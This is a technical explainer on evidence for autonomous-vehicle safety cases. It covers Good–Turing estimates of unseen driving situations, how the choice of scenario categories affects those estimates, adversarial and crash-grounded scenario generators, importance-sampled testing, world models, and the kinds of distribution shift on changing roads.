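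It is tempting to read the total off the curve, by assuming that a nearly flat curve has nearly reached its ceiling. A heavy-tailed example shows the mistake. Let the most common kind have probability 0.61, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on without end, so that the kind in place j has probability 0.61 ÷ j². If the fleet records one event per mile, the expected results are:

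| Miles driven | Kinds found | Kinds found exactly once | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | 437 | 219 | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,381 | 691 | 0.069% |

The number of kinds of situation has no upper limit, and ten times as much driving would more than triple the number found, even though the curve looks almost flat near the end of the million miles. The last 100,000 miles add only about 71 kinds to the 1,310 already found. However far the fleet drives, half of the kinds it has found will have occurred only once.

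The slope of the curve is more useful than its height because it equals the missing mass, the chance that the next event is of a new kind. In this example, the slope falls by a factor of only about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in distance. To reduce the missing mass from 0.069% to 0.0069%, a developer needs 100 million miles. If the number of kinds were small and fixed, the slope would eventually fall much faster. A developer can therefore learn more about the tail by plotting the missing mass at several distances than by estimating it once.

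### Dependent events and changing roads

These calculations all assume that events are independent draws from the same distribution. As in slice tests, counting camera images instead of encounters breaks this assumption. If each of the 60 one-off encounters in the earlier example yields 50 images, N₁ is zero and the estimated missing mass falls from 0.12% to zero. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when neighbouring observations depend strongly on each other, the error of the Good–Turing estimate may not disappear even with unlimited data. The paper also develops an estimator for such sequences.

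Counting encounters instead of images removes most of this error. Some remains, because ten cars from the same fleet may pass the same overturned lorry within an hour. The team should count the lorry once, or it will record ten examples of a kind of situation that occurred only once.

The recordings must also come from the conditions in which the cars will drive. Hauer and colleagues warn that a team that keeps collecting data in flat country is unlikely to find the situations that occur in mountains. The team's estimate may then be accurate for flat country but much too low for the whole ODD. One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each region and season, although each estimate is then based on fewer events.

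Changes on the road after the recordings end have the same effect. If a new type of vehicle appears and soon accounts for 0.1% of events, the estimate stays at 0.12% while the true figure rises to 0.22%.

### How coarse categories make the missing mass look small

The missing mass depends on how finely a developer divides events into kinds. In the earlier example, the 60 one-off kinds might include a deer, a loose horse and an escaped pig. If the developer merges the 60 into ten broader kinds, such as "animal on the road", with six events each, N₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, although the cars will meet the same things. If the developer instead describes every event in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate rises to 100%.

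De Gelder and colleagues give the extreme case of using just two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". Every moment in a dataset belongs to one of them, so a measure of coverage over time reaches 100%.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on highD, a public dataset of German motorway traffic filmed from drones. They trained a neural network to sort three-second recordings of up to nine vehicles into a fixed number of categories. Then they applied Hauer and colleagues' method with p_new = 0.001 and 95% certainty. Their training set has 9,841 scenarios.

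| Categories in use | Scenarios needed | Is the training set large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

The same recordings therefore count as complete or incomplete depending on the number of categories. Finer categories grouped scenarios that were more alike, but they did not make the network noticeably better at predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is still no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

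They also say that their result contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of kinds barely mattered. The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because in both studies the rarest kind determines how many draws are needed. Finer categories matter because they create rarer kinds. Finding a category that holds just one of 9,841 scenarios takes about 29,500 draws for 95% certainty. That is close to the figure for 128 categories, so probably at least one of the 128 held a single scenario. Hauer and colleagues needed 46,007 draws in an example with only 30 kinds, some of them as rare as 0.0001.

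Even the result for 128 categories is weak evidence about real motorways. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane-keeping and lane changes in each direction were about equally common, which they are not in real traffic. Their network also assigns each scenario to the most similar existing category, so a manoeuvre that nobody has seen would go into one of the 128 and not count as new.

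People cause the same problem when they work from a fixed list. Hauer and colleagues took one of their distributions from a study of city driving that had sorted all its data into six predefined kinds, so, as they point out, no new kind could have appeared. Annotators need an option such as "none of these", and somebody has to examine the events given that label. Events that the car's software never noticed or saved will still be missing.

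Ideally, two events would count as the same kind if a system that handles one safely also handles the other safely. A deer and a horse might be one kind for a car that brakes for any large obstacle, but two for a car that has to recognise each. Nobody knows in advance how far a network generalises, so a developer should report the missing mass for several levels of detail in how events are grouped, and explain which level the safety case uses.

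### When the surprises are worse than average

An estimate of 1,200 surprises a week includes harmless ones, such as grass-covered vans, as well as dangerous ones, such as flooded lanes. There is no good reason to assume that unseen kinds are at most as severe as the known ones. Road users try to avoid dangerous situations, which may make severe kinds rarer and therefore more likely to be missing from the training data. But many rare events are merely odd, so the unseen kinds could also be less severe.

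A developer can partly avoid the assumption by counting only critical kinds. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) restricts the Good–Turing estimate to a chosen set of "interesting" items. If safety engineers judge 12 of the 60 one-off kinds critical, the missing mass of critical kinds is about 12 ÷ 50,000 = 0.024%, or 240 events a week. The engineers must be able to recognise a critical kind when they see it, but they don't need to list the critical kinds beforehand.

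They could also give each kind j a severity c_j. The sum of the severities of the one-off kinds, divided by n, estimates the severity-weighted missing mass, Σ p_j · c_j over the unseen kinds. But this estimate can depend on a single event, so the harm that surprises may do is much harder to estimate than their number. If 59 of the one-off kinds have severity 1 and the other has severity 1,000, the sum is 1,059. If the severe event had not occurred during the recordings, the sum would have been 59, about 18 times smaller.

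### Searching for what is missing

A developer cannot work out what to add to the data from an estimate of the missing mass. De Gelder and colleagues look for parts of existing recordings that no listed category describes. They divided highD into 109,986 recordings, each from the viewpoint of a different vehicle, and searched them for ten categories of scenario, such as a cut-in or an approach to a slower vehicle. These categories covered about 75% of the recorded time. In the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list.

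Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this coverage to 100% without giving any more information about danger. A second measure, which checks whether each nearby vehicle has a main role in some scenario, is more informative. It showed that the categories ignored the vehicle in front of the leading one, which can be very close in a traffic jam. An engineer who saw this gap could add chain braking to the list. De Gelder and colleagues warn that errors in detecting scenarios can raise or lower such scores, and they leave it to future work to decide how high a score should be.

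An earlier method measures variety within a known activity. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, describe each instance of an activity, such as braking, by a few numbers. They estimate how these numbers are distributed and use the expected error of that estimate to measure completeness. This can show that a dataset has too little variety in braking, but not that an entire class of scenario is missing, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

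Other methods detect novelty by comparing the features of situations instead of checking a list. *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* groups recorded scenarios by a measure of how similar they are. Roßberg and colleagues also mention work on open-world learning, in which a system can create a new category for an event that fits none of the old ones. This removes the fixed list but still needs a threshold and a measure of similarity, as the density definition of a corner case does. For example, if the only features are position and speed, a child and a litter bin at the kerb may count as similar.

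Experts can also search for missing situations through hazard analysis, which Hauer and colleagues include as an alternative to automatic grouping. If the experts write their list before seeing the recordings, the team can measure how well they did. Suppose 45 of the 60 one-off kinds were on the list. The other 15 would give an estimate that 15 ÷ 50,000 = 0.03% of the events the fleet meets, or about 300 a week, are neither in the data nor on the list.

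The same approach can help a team decide where to record next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses the estimate to choose which of several sources is most likely to yield a new interesting item. Suppose night-time driving in one district has produced eight critical kinds seen only once in 4,000 events, and motorway driving has produced five in 40,000. The chance that the next event is of a new critical kind is about 0.2% in the district at night and 0.0125% on the motorway, so the next event is about 16 times as likely to be of a new critical kind if the team records in the district.

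### From the frequency of surprises to their consequences

The coverage claim holds only if situations nobody listed add little to the total risk. The missing mass gives the exposure to these situations, but the developer also needs the probability that the system handles an unseen kind wrongly and the harm that follows. With 1,200 surprises a week, a 1% failure rate means 12 failures a week, and a 10% rate means 120.

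The one-off kinds can provide some evidence about this too. A developer can train the network on data with all 60 removed, so that they are unseen kinds to it, and then test the whole system on them in simulation. If the system fails on three of the 60, the failure rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 14%. That corresponds to roughly 60 failures a week, with a plausible range of about 12 to 170. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 1,200 would widen that range.

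The range is wide because there are only 60 test cases, and the developer cannot collect more at will. The developer would have a stronger argument if it explained why the car responds safely to things it does not recognise, for example by slowing down for any solid object in its path. It would also need evidence that this response is safe, because stopping for an unfamiliar object may be safe on a quiet street but can create a hazard on a motorway.

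## Do searched-out, staged and generated situations fill the gaps?

A developer whose training data include too few examples of partly hidden children at dusk can search existing recordings for more, stage the situation on a test track, alter a recorded scene in simulation, or generate a new scene with a learned model. Searching and staging give real sensor data. Altered and generated scenes are easier to produce in large numbers, but a reviewer has to ask how closely they resemble real road scenes.

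### Searching fleet recordings

A fleet records far more than anyone labels, so some missing situations may already be in storage. To catch hazards that triggers such as hard braking miss, developers can run a new model in shadow mode alongside the old one. The new model plans a path from the same sensor data but does not control the car. Software compares the two plans and saves the clip if they differ by more than a set amount, for example because the new model would have braked for something that the old one drove past. If both models overlook a child, the plans match and the software saves nothing, which is a real risk when the models share training data. Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so it cannot show what would have happened if the new model had been driving.

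Retrieval works on stored clips. A network converts each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar clips get similar lists. If the developers trained the network on images and captions together, an engineer can type "person carrying a mattress" and see the closest matches. The engineer can also search with a clip, so a clip of an escaped pig may lead to other loose animals. But a text query finds only what somebody thinks to ask for, and if the network gives wheelchair users and cyclists similar embeddings, a search for one will also return the other.

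In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues call real recordings the foundation of training because they contain natural interactions and regional driving habits, but note that they are costly and depend on chance. Searching these recordings can find only situations the fleet has met. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million driverless miles in *The Waymo World Model*. Over that distance, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles should have come up about 20 times. A situation that occurs once in a billion miles has an e^(−0.2) ≈ 82% chance of never having come up.

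### Staging on a test track

On a closed track, the developer tests the real car with its own sensors, tyres and brakes. The developer can therefore check values that are only assumptions in a simulator, such as the stopping distance on a wet road. Staging suits known dangers that a team can recreate with dummies and props, but it adds little variety and reveals no danger that the team did not think of.

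Engineers can use virtual traffic to make track tests more varied. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving software Autoware on a 4 km highway track and an urban track. A traffic simulator surrounded the real car with virtual vehicles that responded to it, so the team could repeat dangerous cut-ins without risking a real collision.

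A car's camera cannot detect a vehicle that exists only in a computer, so the driving software has to receive information about it some other way. A test that uses such a vehicle therefore provides more evidence about planning and braking than about detection.

### Altering recorded scenes

To alter a recorded scene, software first works out the road layout and the path of every road user. An engineer or a search program then changes one of the paths, and the simulator runs the planner in the altered scene. If the planner uses camera images, the simulator must also render the images the cameras would have captured. NeuroNCAP does this by reconstructing the scene from the recording.

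Waymo says that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. Waymo was promoting an alternative when it said this, but the limitation follows from the method, because the recording has no images of things that come into view only on the new route.

Developers can use this method to fill gaps in behaviour, for example by turning one recorded merge into a hundred cut-ins at different speeds and distances. It cannot add an object that no camera recorded, and any error in the recovered paths carries over into the new scenes.

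### How an adversarial generator works

Engineers who choose the alterations by hand produce only dangers they can imagine. An adversarial generator searches for changes that make a particular planner fail. Seyam and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, built one to improve SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

To make an attack more effective, the search has to work out how a small change in the attacking vehicle's steering would affect the planner's path. Both planners take camera images, so every trial would require new video. Rendering a 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), and an attack needs about 60 trials. Finding 50 scenes this way would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. Seyam and colleagues avoid most of this cost by searching without images:

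1. *Distil the planner into a substitute.* A planner's perception part turns images into internal features c, and its planning head turns these features into a path τ. The researchers copy the head unchanged and put a small adapter A in front of it. The adapter takes a list b of the true positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. They train it to make ‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 · ‖τ̂ − τ‖² small, where τ̂ is the substitute's path. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with about 90 million in each full planner.
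2. *Search for attacks.* The search sets one vehicle's acceleration and steering at every moment, and equations of vehicle motion turn these into a path. It adjusts them so that the vehicle and the test car reach the same point at the same time, while the attacker stays on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The substitute replans as the attacker moves. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, the search sorts attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by approach angle and timing, and keeps the one that comes closest to the car in each cell.
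3. *Find an escape.* With the attacker's path fixed, another search looks for safe paths for the test car. The researchers discard the scene if no path clears the attacker by 4 m after a reaction delay of one second, as happened with 15% of attacks. Otherwise, the path with the most clearance becomes the right answer for training.
4. *Render and fine-tune.* An image generator turns 50 scenes per planner into video. The researchers then continue training the planner (fine-tuning) on these scenes mixed with ordinary nuScenes recordings, and adjust only its planning head. They repeat each scene eight times, so the emergencies make up about 13.6% of the samples.

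The search takes about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the planners on 50 scenes from each of three simpler methods. "Recovery" scenes move the test car off its recorded path and show it how to return, with no attacker. Scripted scenes put a stationary or oncoming vehicle on its route. Challenger-style scenes make a vehicle pass close by while the test car keeps to its recorded path. The researchers also trained each planner on the scenes found for the other one. The table gives the collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs for every row except the first:

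| Scenes added in fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Found by attacking the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Found by attacking the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The planners' collision rates on ordinary nuScenes recordings hardly changed, so their improvement in emergencies did not make them worse at routine driving, at least on that open-loop measure.

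DiffusionDrive's improvement fell from 18.3 to 6.7 percentage points when it trained on SparseDrive's scenes. A library of dangerous scenes may therefore be much less useful after the developer changes the planner, so a safety case that relies on such a library should include a new search after a major update. Theocharous and colleagues also achieved only a small improvement with UniAD, which suggests that some planners may gain little from such scenes.

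Part of the gain comes from better labels. When the researchers kept the scripted scenes but used their own escape paths as labels, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. With maximum braking as the label in every scene, the rate was 33.1%. The targeted attacks accounted for the remaining drop, from 30.8% to 19.2%.

Which added scenes work best also depends on the test. On the open-loop Challenger test, DiffusionDrive improved most with the Challenger-style scenes, from 1.67% to 0.63%, but those scenes did not help it in the closed-loop test. A developer who looked only at open-loop scores would have picked the worst of the five sets.

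On ordinary recordings, the real planner collided in 60% to 67% of the cases where the substitute predicted a collision, compared with about 1.5% of cases overall. But the substitute failed to predict 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. The search also cannot find crashes that happen because the planner overlooked a vehicle, since the adapter receives every vehicle's true position. Seyam and colleagues accept this limitation because both planners had usually detected the vehicles they hit on NeuroNCAP. Their scenes contain one attacking vehicle and no attacking pedestrians or cyclists, so the method does not yet cover the child at dusk.

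### Attackers modelled on real crashes

A search that rewards near-collisions may produce attackers that drive unlike any real person. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding) by choosing attackers that resemble road users in real crashes.

The researchers started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They removed those with poor images, too little lead-up or an unavoidable collision, which left about 144. Software estimated the vehicles' paths from the video, and the researchers labelled the behaviour of 385 road users as safe, neutral or unsafe.

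There were too few crash examples to train a large network on their own, so the team first trained one on Waymo's public recordings of traffic movements. An automatic rule compared what each road user did with what would have happened if it had stayed in its lane at constant speed, and labelled the behaviour unsafe if it made the situation clearly more dangerous. The team then used the crash examples to refine the network's representation.

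To build an attack, another network generates 32 plausible paths for one vehicle. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the test car's earlier paths, then picks the one whose representation is nearest to those of known unsafe behaviour. Stoler and colleagues replaced the scoring rules of two older generators, CAT and SEAL, with this one.

They then trained driving agents by trial and error in the simulator MetaDrive, using 400 recorded scenes and the altered versions. They tested the agents on seven sets: ordinary scenes, hard scenes and five sets of altered ones. The results are averages over all seven, with four training runs per method:

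| Alterations used in training | Success | Crash | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 9.2%, but success rates rose by only 3.6 percentage points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL. Crash rates barely changed, so most of the gain comes from agents leaving the road less often.

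Results from the older generators help to explain why. Training with CAT reduced crashes by about ten points compared with unaltered scenes, but it increased road departures by about as much. The agents apparently learned to swerve away from aggressive vehicles without learning where the road ended. RCG's attackers are less extreme and defeat the agents less often, yet agents trained against them do better overall. Training with a third generator, GOOSE, lowered the success rate to 31.2%, below the rate for training with no attacks.

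Even the best of these agents succeeded in only 55.5% of ordinary scenes, so the comparison is better evidence about the generators than about how much a competent robotaxi planner would gain. RCG makes attackers more realistic, while the method of Seyam and colleagues aims them at one planner's mistakes. No one has compared the two methods on the same planner.

### Skipping uneventful driving without biasing the estimate

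Feng and colleagues designed a test environment that makes crashes common, as NeuroNCAP does, but also estimates how often they would happen in normal traffic.

Most of the vehicles around the test car behave as recorded human drivers do. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a higher probability than on the road. Let x be everything that happens in one test, P(x) its probability in natural traffic, q(x) its probability in the test environment, and I(x) a number that is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The natural crash rate is then

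Σ P(x) · I(x) = Σ q(x) · I(x) · P(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over tests in the artificial environment, with each crash weighted by P(x)/q(x). If drivers cut in once in 10,000 such moments on the road but once in ten in the test, a crash that follows a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. This is the same correction as for an enriched test set. The result is "unbiased", meaning right on average, provided that the artificial environment can produce every crash that natural traffic can.

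Choosing q is the difficult part. A poor choice leaves a few crashes with very large weights, and the estimate jumps whenever one occurs. Feng and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Crashes with large weights reduce the reward, so the network learns when and how often to make dangerous moves to keep the estimate steady.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because of the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the uneventful steps from the training data and join up those that remain, so that the signal from a crash passes back directly through the moments that led to it. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of keeping the moment when a driver runs a red light and dropping the long stretches of expected behaviour. The method is called "dense" reinforcement learning because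 it concentrates the useful information.

Whether a moment is critical depends on a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. In the other moments, the choice of manoeuvre doesn't affect the outcome, so dropping them removes noise without shifting the average signal. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on this idea and defines a state as critical if its estimated value is above zero, where rewards come only from crashes.

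In one experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 whenever the test car crashed. Removing the uncritical data eliminated 80.5% of episodes and 99.3% of steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

For the main test, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway:

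| | Natural traffic | Trained test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the comparison | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share ending in a crash, before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Tests needed for the chosen precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The method thus needed about 2,100 times fewer tests. At a simulated roundabout, it needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million. Feng and colleagues report that it sped up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments.

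The weighted crash rate agreed with the natural one, but the natural rate is itself imprecise. At the rate in the table, 234 million natural tests contain only about 37 crashes, which gives a standard error of roughly 16%. Comparisons for individual types of crash use even fewer crashes.

A method that is right on average can still give a wrong result in a single test campaign. When Feng and colleagues let the network learn from the crashes its own current behaviour produced, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging behaviour. A developer who uses the method should therefore check that the environment does not underrepresent some kinds of crash.

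The estimate is unbiased relative to P, the model of natural traffic, but P may be wrong. If the recordings behind P contain no flooded lanes or escaped animals, the method assigns them zero probability, and running more tests cannot correct this. The method can measure the known part of the risk with much less testing, but it does not reduce the missing mass.

### World models

A driving world model is a network trained to predict how a scene will continue. It compresses recent camera images into an internal state and uses that state and the car's intended action to predict the next one. It then turns the prediction into new images and repeats the process. Developers can also control it with a map of the road, positions for other vehicles or a written instruction. Unlike a reconstruction, it can fill in views that no camera recorded.

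World models use each prediction as input for the next, so small errors accumulate. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists drift over long sequences among the problems of these models, along with hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the input.

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this training lets its model simulate situations its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model produces lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo also says the model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded, and that it stays realistic on routes where reconstructions fail.

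Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports these as the company's claims. The announcement contains only descriptions and demonstrations, with no comparison of generated and recorded lidar data for the same scene and no crash rates from before and after training on generated scenes.

The British developer Wayve and the chip maker Nvidia have similar models, called GAIA and Cosmos-Drive-Dreams. Xu and colleagues discuss using them to create driving scenes and to replay recorded scenes with different outcomes. They warn that virtual data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

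World models can fill gaps that the other sources cannot, especially strange objects, extreme weather and places where the fleet has never driven. They help less with situations that nobody has thought of, because an engineer has to request a specific scene, such as one with an elephant. If the model instead generates scenes at random, their frequencies will reflect its training videos rather than the operational design domain (ODD).

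### When generated scenes can count as evidence

A developer can use a generated scene for training or for testing, and a test demands more of it. If training on odd-looking scenes improves a planner's performance on new real ones, the improvement counts however odd the scenes look. In a simulated test, an unrealistic scene can make the result itself wrong. To rely on such tests, a developer needs to support four premises:

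- The events are physically and behaviourally plausible.
- The simulated sensor data are faithful in the details that affect the car's response.
- The generator produces varied scenes instead of repeating a few patterns.
- Performance in simulation carries over to real roads.

The first premise is easier to defend for physical plausibility than for behaviour. Limits on steering and acceleration rule out impossible movements, and discarding scenes with no escape keeps the planner from learning from them. To check behaviour, Stoler and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of the attackers' accelerations and that of the same vehicles in the original recordings. Adding RCG reduced this distance from 0.160 to 0.117 with SEAL, but only from 0.291 to 0.281 with CAT. The recordings show ordinary driving, so a faithful copy of a real crash might also score badly, and Stoler and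 colleagues call the measure a rough proxy.

For sensor data, researchers often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a standard network and compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A low value means that the two collections look alike overall. *HanoiWorld* (2026) points out that such scores may not measure physical plausibility or relevance to planning. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 20 wide covers less than 0.1% of an 848-by-1,600-pixel image. If the pedestrian flickers or briefly vanishes, the score may hardly change, but the car may fail to brake. A better check is to render a recorded scene and compare the detector's output on the real and rendered versions, object by object.

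The results of Seyam and colleagues give some support. They trained on video from one type of renderer and tested on another, so the planners had learned more than the quirks of one renderer. But they checked the substitute planner's accuracy only on real images, because the real planner's internal features might shift on synthetic ones. Lidar is a further problem for unusual objects. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar data, and Waymo added the lidar output in later training. If the fleet has never scanned an elephant, Waymo has no real scan to compare with the simulated scan.

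The variety of scenes depends on the search as well as the generator. Seyam and colleagues' grid of attacks produced six recognisable types, including cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the car, but they kept only the closest attack from each original scene. The final scenes for DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats. Seyam and colleagues attribute this to the planner's weakness, since the same search found a wider mixture for SparseDrive. Even so, head-on scenarios remained the hardest for both planners after fine-tuning, and SparseDrive did better on them when fine-tuned on the scripted and Challenger-style scenes instead.

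A developer could apply the Good–Turing estimate to a generator's output to find out whether it still produces new kinds of scene. The estimate would apply only to the generator's output. If the generator has stopped producing new kinds of scene, the estimate will be near zero, even if real traffic contains many kinds that it has never produced.

Evidence for transfer to real roads is the weakest. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Because of this gap, a car may fail in simulation but cope on the road, which wastes effort, or pass in simulation but fail on the road, which is dangerous. Developers try to narrow the gap by calibrating simulated vehicle dynamics, connecting real hardware to the simulator, or randomly varying simulated conditions so that the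 network does not depend on any one of them.

Neither Seyam and colleagues nor Stoler and colleagues tested their planners on a road or a track. Feng and colleagues used a real car, but with virtual traffic. Their results support the claim that the method works with real vehicle dynamics, but don't show whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

A developer can measure part of the gap by staging a random sample of the situations that the car passed in simulation. If the car passes 59 staged situations in a row, the same calculation as for miss rates gives 95% confidence that it would fail on the track in fewer than 5% of the situations it passed in simulation. That result covers only situations that a team can stage, which include a child stepping out from behind a van but not a tornado.

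## How does the driving environment change, and how far does performance fall?

Coverage evidence describes the roads as they were when the developer collected the data. The persistence claim is about the roads afterwards, so to support it the developer has to know what can change and how much worse the system performs after those changes.

Let x be a sensor reading and y the correct output for it, such as "pedestrian" for an image or "give way" for a scene. The development data follow a joint distribution p₀(x, y), and what the car meets at a later time t follows p_t(x, y). There are two ways to split such a distribution:

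p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

The first multiplies how often an input occurs by how likely each answer is for that input. The second multiplies how often an answer occurs by how likely each input is when that answer is correct. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, uses these factors to define three kinds of shift:

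- *Covariate shift:* p_t(x) ≠ p₀(x), but p_t(y | x) = p₀(y | x). Fog makes a pedestrian look paler, but the correct label is still "pedestrian".
- *Prior shift:* p_t(y) ≠ p₀(y), but p_t(x | y) = p₀(x | y). E-scooters become more common, but each one looks the same as before.
- *Concept shift:* p_t(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x). In January 2022, the British Highway Code began telling drivers who turn into a side road to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it, as well as to those already crossing. A waiting pedestrian looks the same as before, but the right response has changed.

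In the risk formula, prior shift changes p_t(s), the probability of meeting situation s. Covariate shift usually raises q_t(s), the probability that the car handles s wrongly, because the network receives input unlike its training data. Concept shift also raises q_t(s), even if the network's output stays the same, because that output is now wrong.

How useful the old recordings remain depends on the type of shift. After a covariate shift, their labels are still correct, but the developer needs to add new recordings. After a prior shift, changing the proportions in the old data may be enough. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, so training on more of the old data can make the system worse.

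Definitions vary, which can confuse readers of a safety case. De Candido also counts a change in p(x | y) as concept shift. Fog changes how pedestrians look, so under this wider definition most covariate shifts would be concept shifts too. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Distributional shift*, treat concept shift as separate from distributional shift. A developer who claims robustness against distributional shift should therefore state whether the claim includes changes in the rules.

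### When e-scooters become common

Suppose that e-scooters make up 0.1% of the road users a car encounters, and that its detector misses 20% of them but only 1% of everything else. The overall miss rate is

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 1% ≈ 1.02%.

A few years later, e-scooters make up 3% of encounters. Neither the detector nor the look of an e-scooter has changed, so this is a pure prior shift. The overall miss rate is now

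0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.57%.

| Per million encounters | E-scooters at 0.1% | E-scooters at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed e-scooters | 200 | 6,000 |
| Other misses | 9,990 | 9,700 |
| E-scooters' share of all misses | 2% | 38% |

The overall rate rises by about half a percentage point, while missed e-scooters become thirty times as frequent. If missing an e-scooter rider does five times as much harm as the average other miss, the risk becomes 3.6 times as high.

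The model used earlier to divide up a dataset gives a rough idea of how much e-scooter data the car now needs. With b = 0.5, the best number of examples grows with exposure to the power 2/3, so thirty times the exposure calls for about ten times as many examples. That would reduce the miss rate for e-scooters from 20% to about 6%. The car would still miss about nine times as many e-scooters as it did originally, because the data grow more slowly than the exposure and the error rate falls more slowly than the data grow.

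The calculation assumes that the original data contained some e-scooters. If they contained none, p₀(y) is zero and there are no examples to reweight. The developer then has to collect and label e-scooter examples as a new class, with no measured miss rate to start from.

### Hours, seasons, years and sudden breaks

Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues divide concept shift into sudden, gradual and cyclic. The same division is useful for all changes on the road. Light and traffic change within hours and return the next day. Snow, bare trees and winter coats return every year. Vehicle designs and ways of getting around change over several years and mostly do not change back. A new law takes effect, or a rebuilt junction opens, on a single day.

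Even a full year of recordings contains only one winter, and it may have been a mild one.

A sudden change can be easier to handle than a gradual one if it is announced in advance. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. A planner that had learned the old limit from recordings of Welsh drivers would have been wrong as soon as the limit changed, but its developer would have known the date long in advance. A gradual change, such as e-scooters becoming common, has no such date. Some sudden changes also come without notice, such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, whose effect on online shopping Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues use as an example.

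### What changes on the road, and how good the evidence is

It is easy to list changes that might harm a network. The support for them is uneven:

| Change | Main kind of shift | Speed | Support for an effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooters spread | Prior, or a new class | Years | Engineers' judgement |
| Clothing | Covariate | Seasons and years | Indirect, from a simulator |
| Vehicle designs | Covariate | Years | Conjecture by analogy |
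| Road layouts | Covariate | Overnight at one site | Comparisons between places |
| Traffic rules | Concept | Overnight | Follows from the definition |
| Sensors age | Covariate | Months and years | Artificially degraded video |
| People adapt to driverless cars | Concept | Years | Conjecture |

E-scooters have undoubtedly spread. Abrecht and colleagues predict, based on engineers' judgement, that a network not trained on e-scooters would mistake their riders for pedestrians. The consequence depends on the planner, since a rider classified as a pedestrian but moving at 20 km/h may reach the crossing well before the predicted time.

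SMIRK's safety cage had trouble with the simulated construction worker, which suggests that unfamiliar clothes can affect performance. That result does not show how much fashion changes in five years or how far performance falls as a result.

A new model of car still has wheels, windows and lights, so a detector may well recognise it. A delivery robot on the pavement is closer to a new class of object. Both statements are guesses until somebody tests a particular detector on such cars and robots.

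When a sign is redesigned but keeps its meaning, the change is a covariate shift, and a developer can add pictures of the new sign to the old data. When the sign stays the same but the law attached to it changes, the developer has to correct the old labels.

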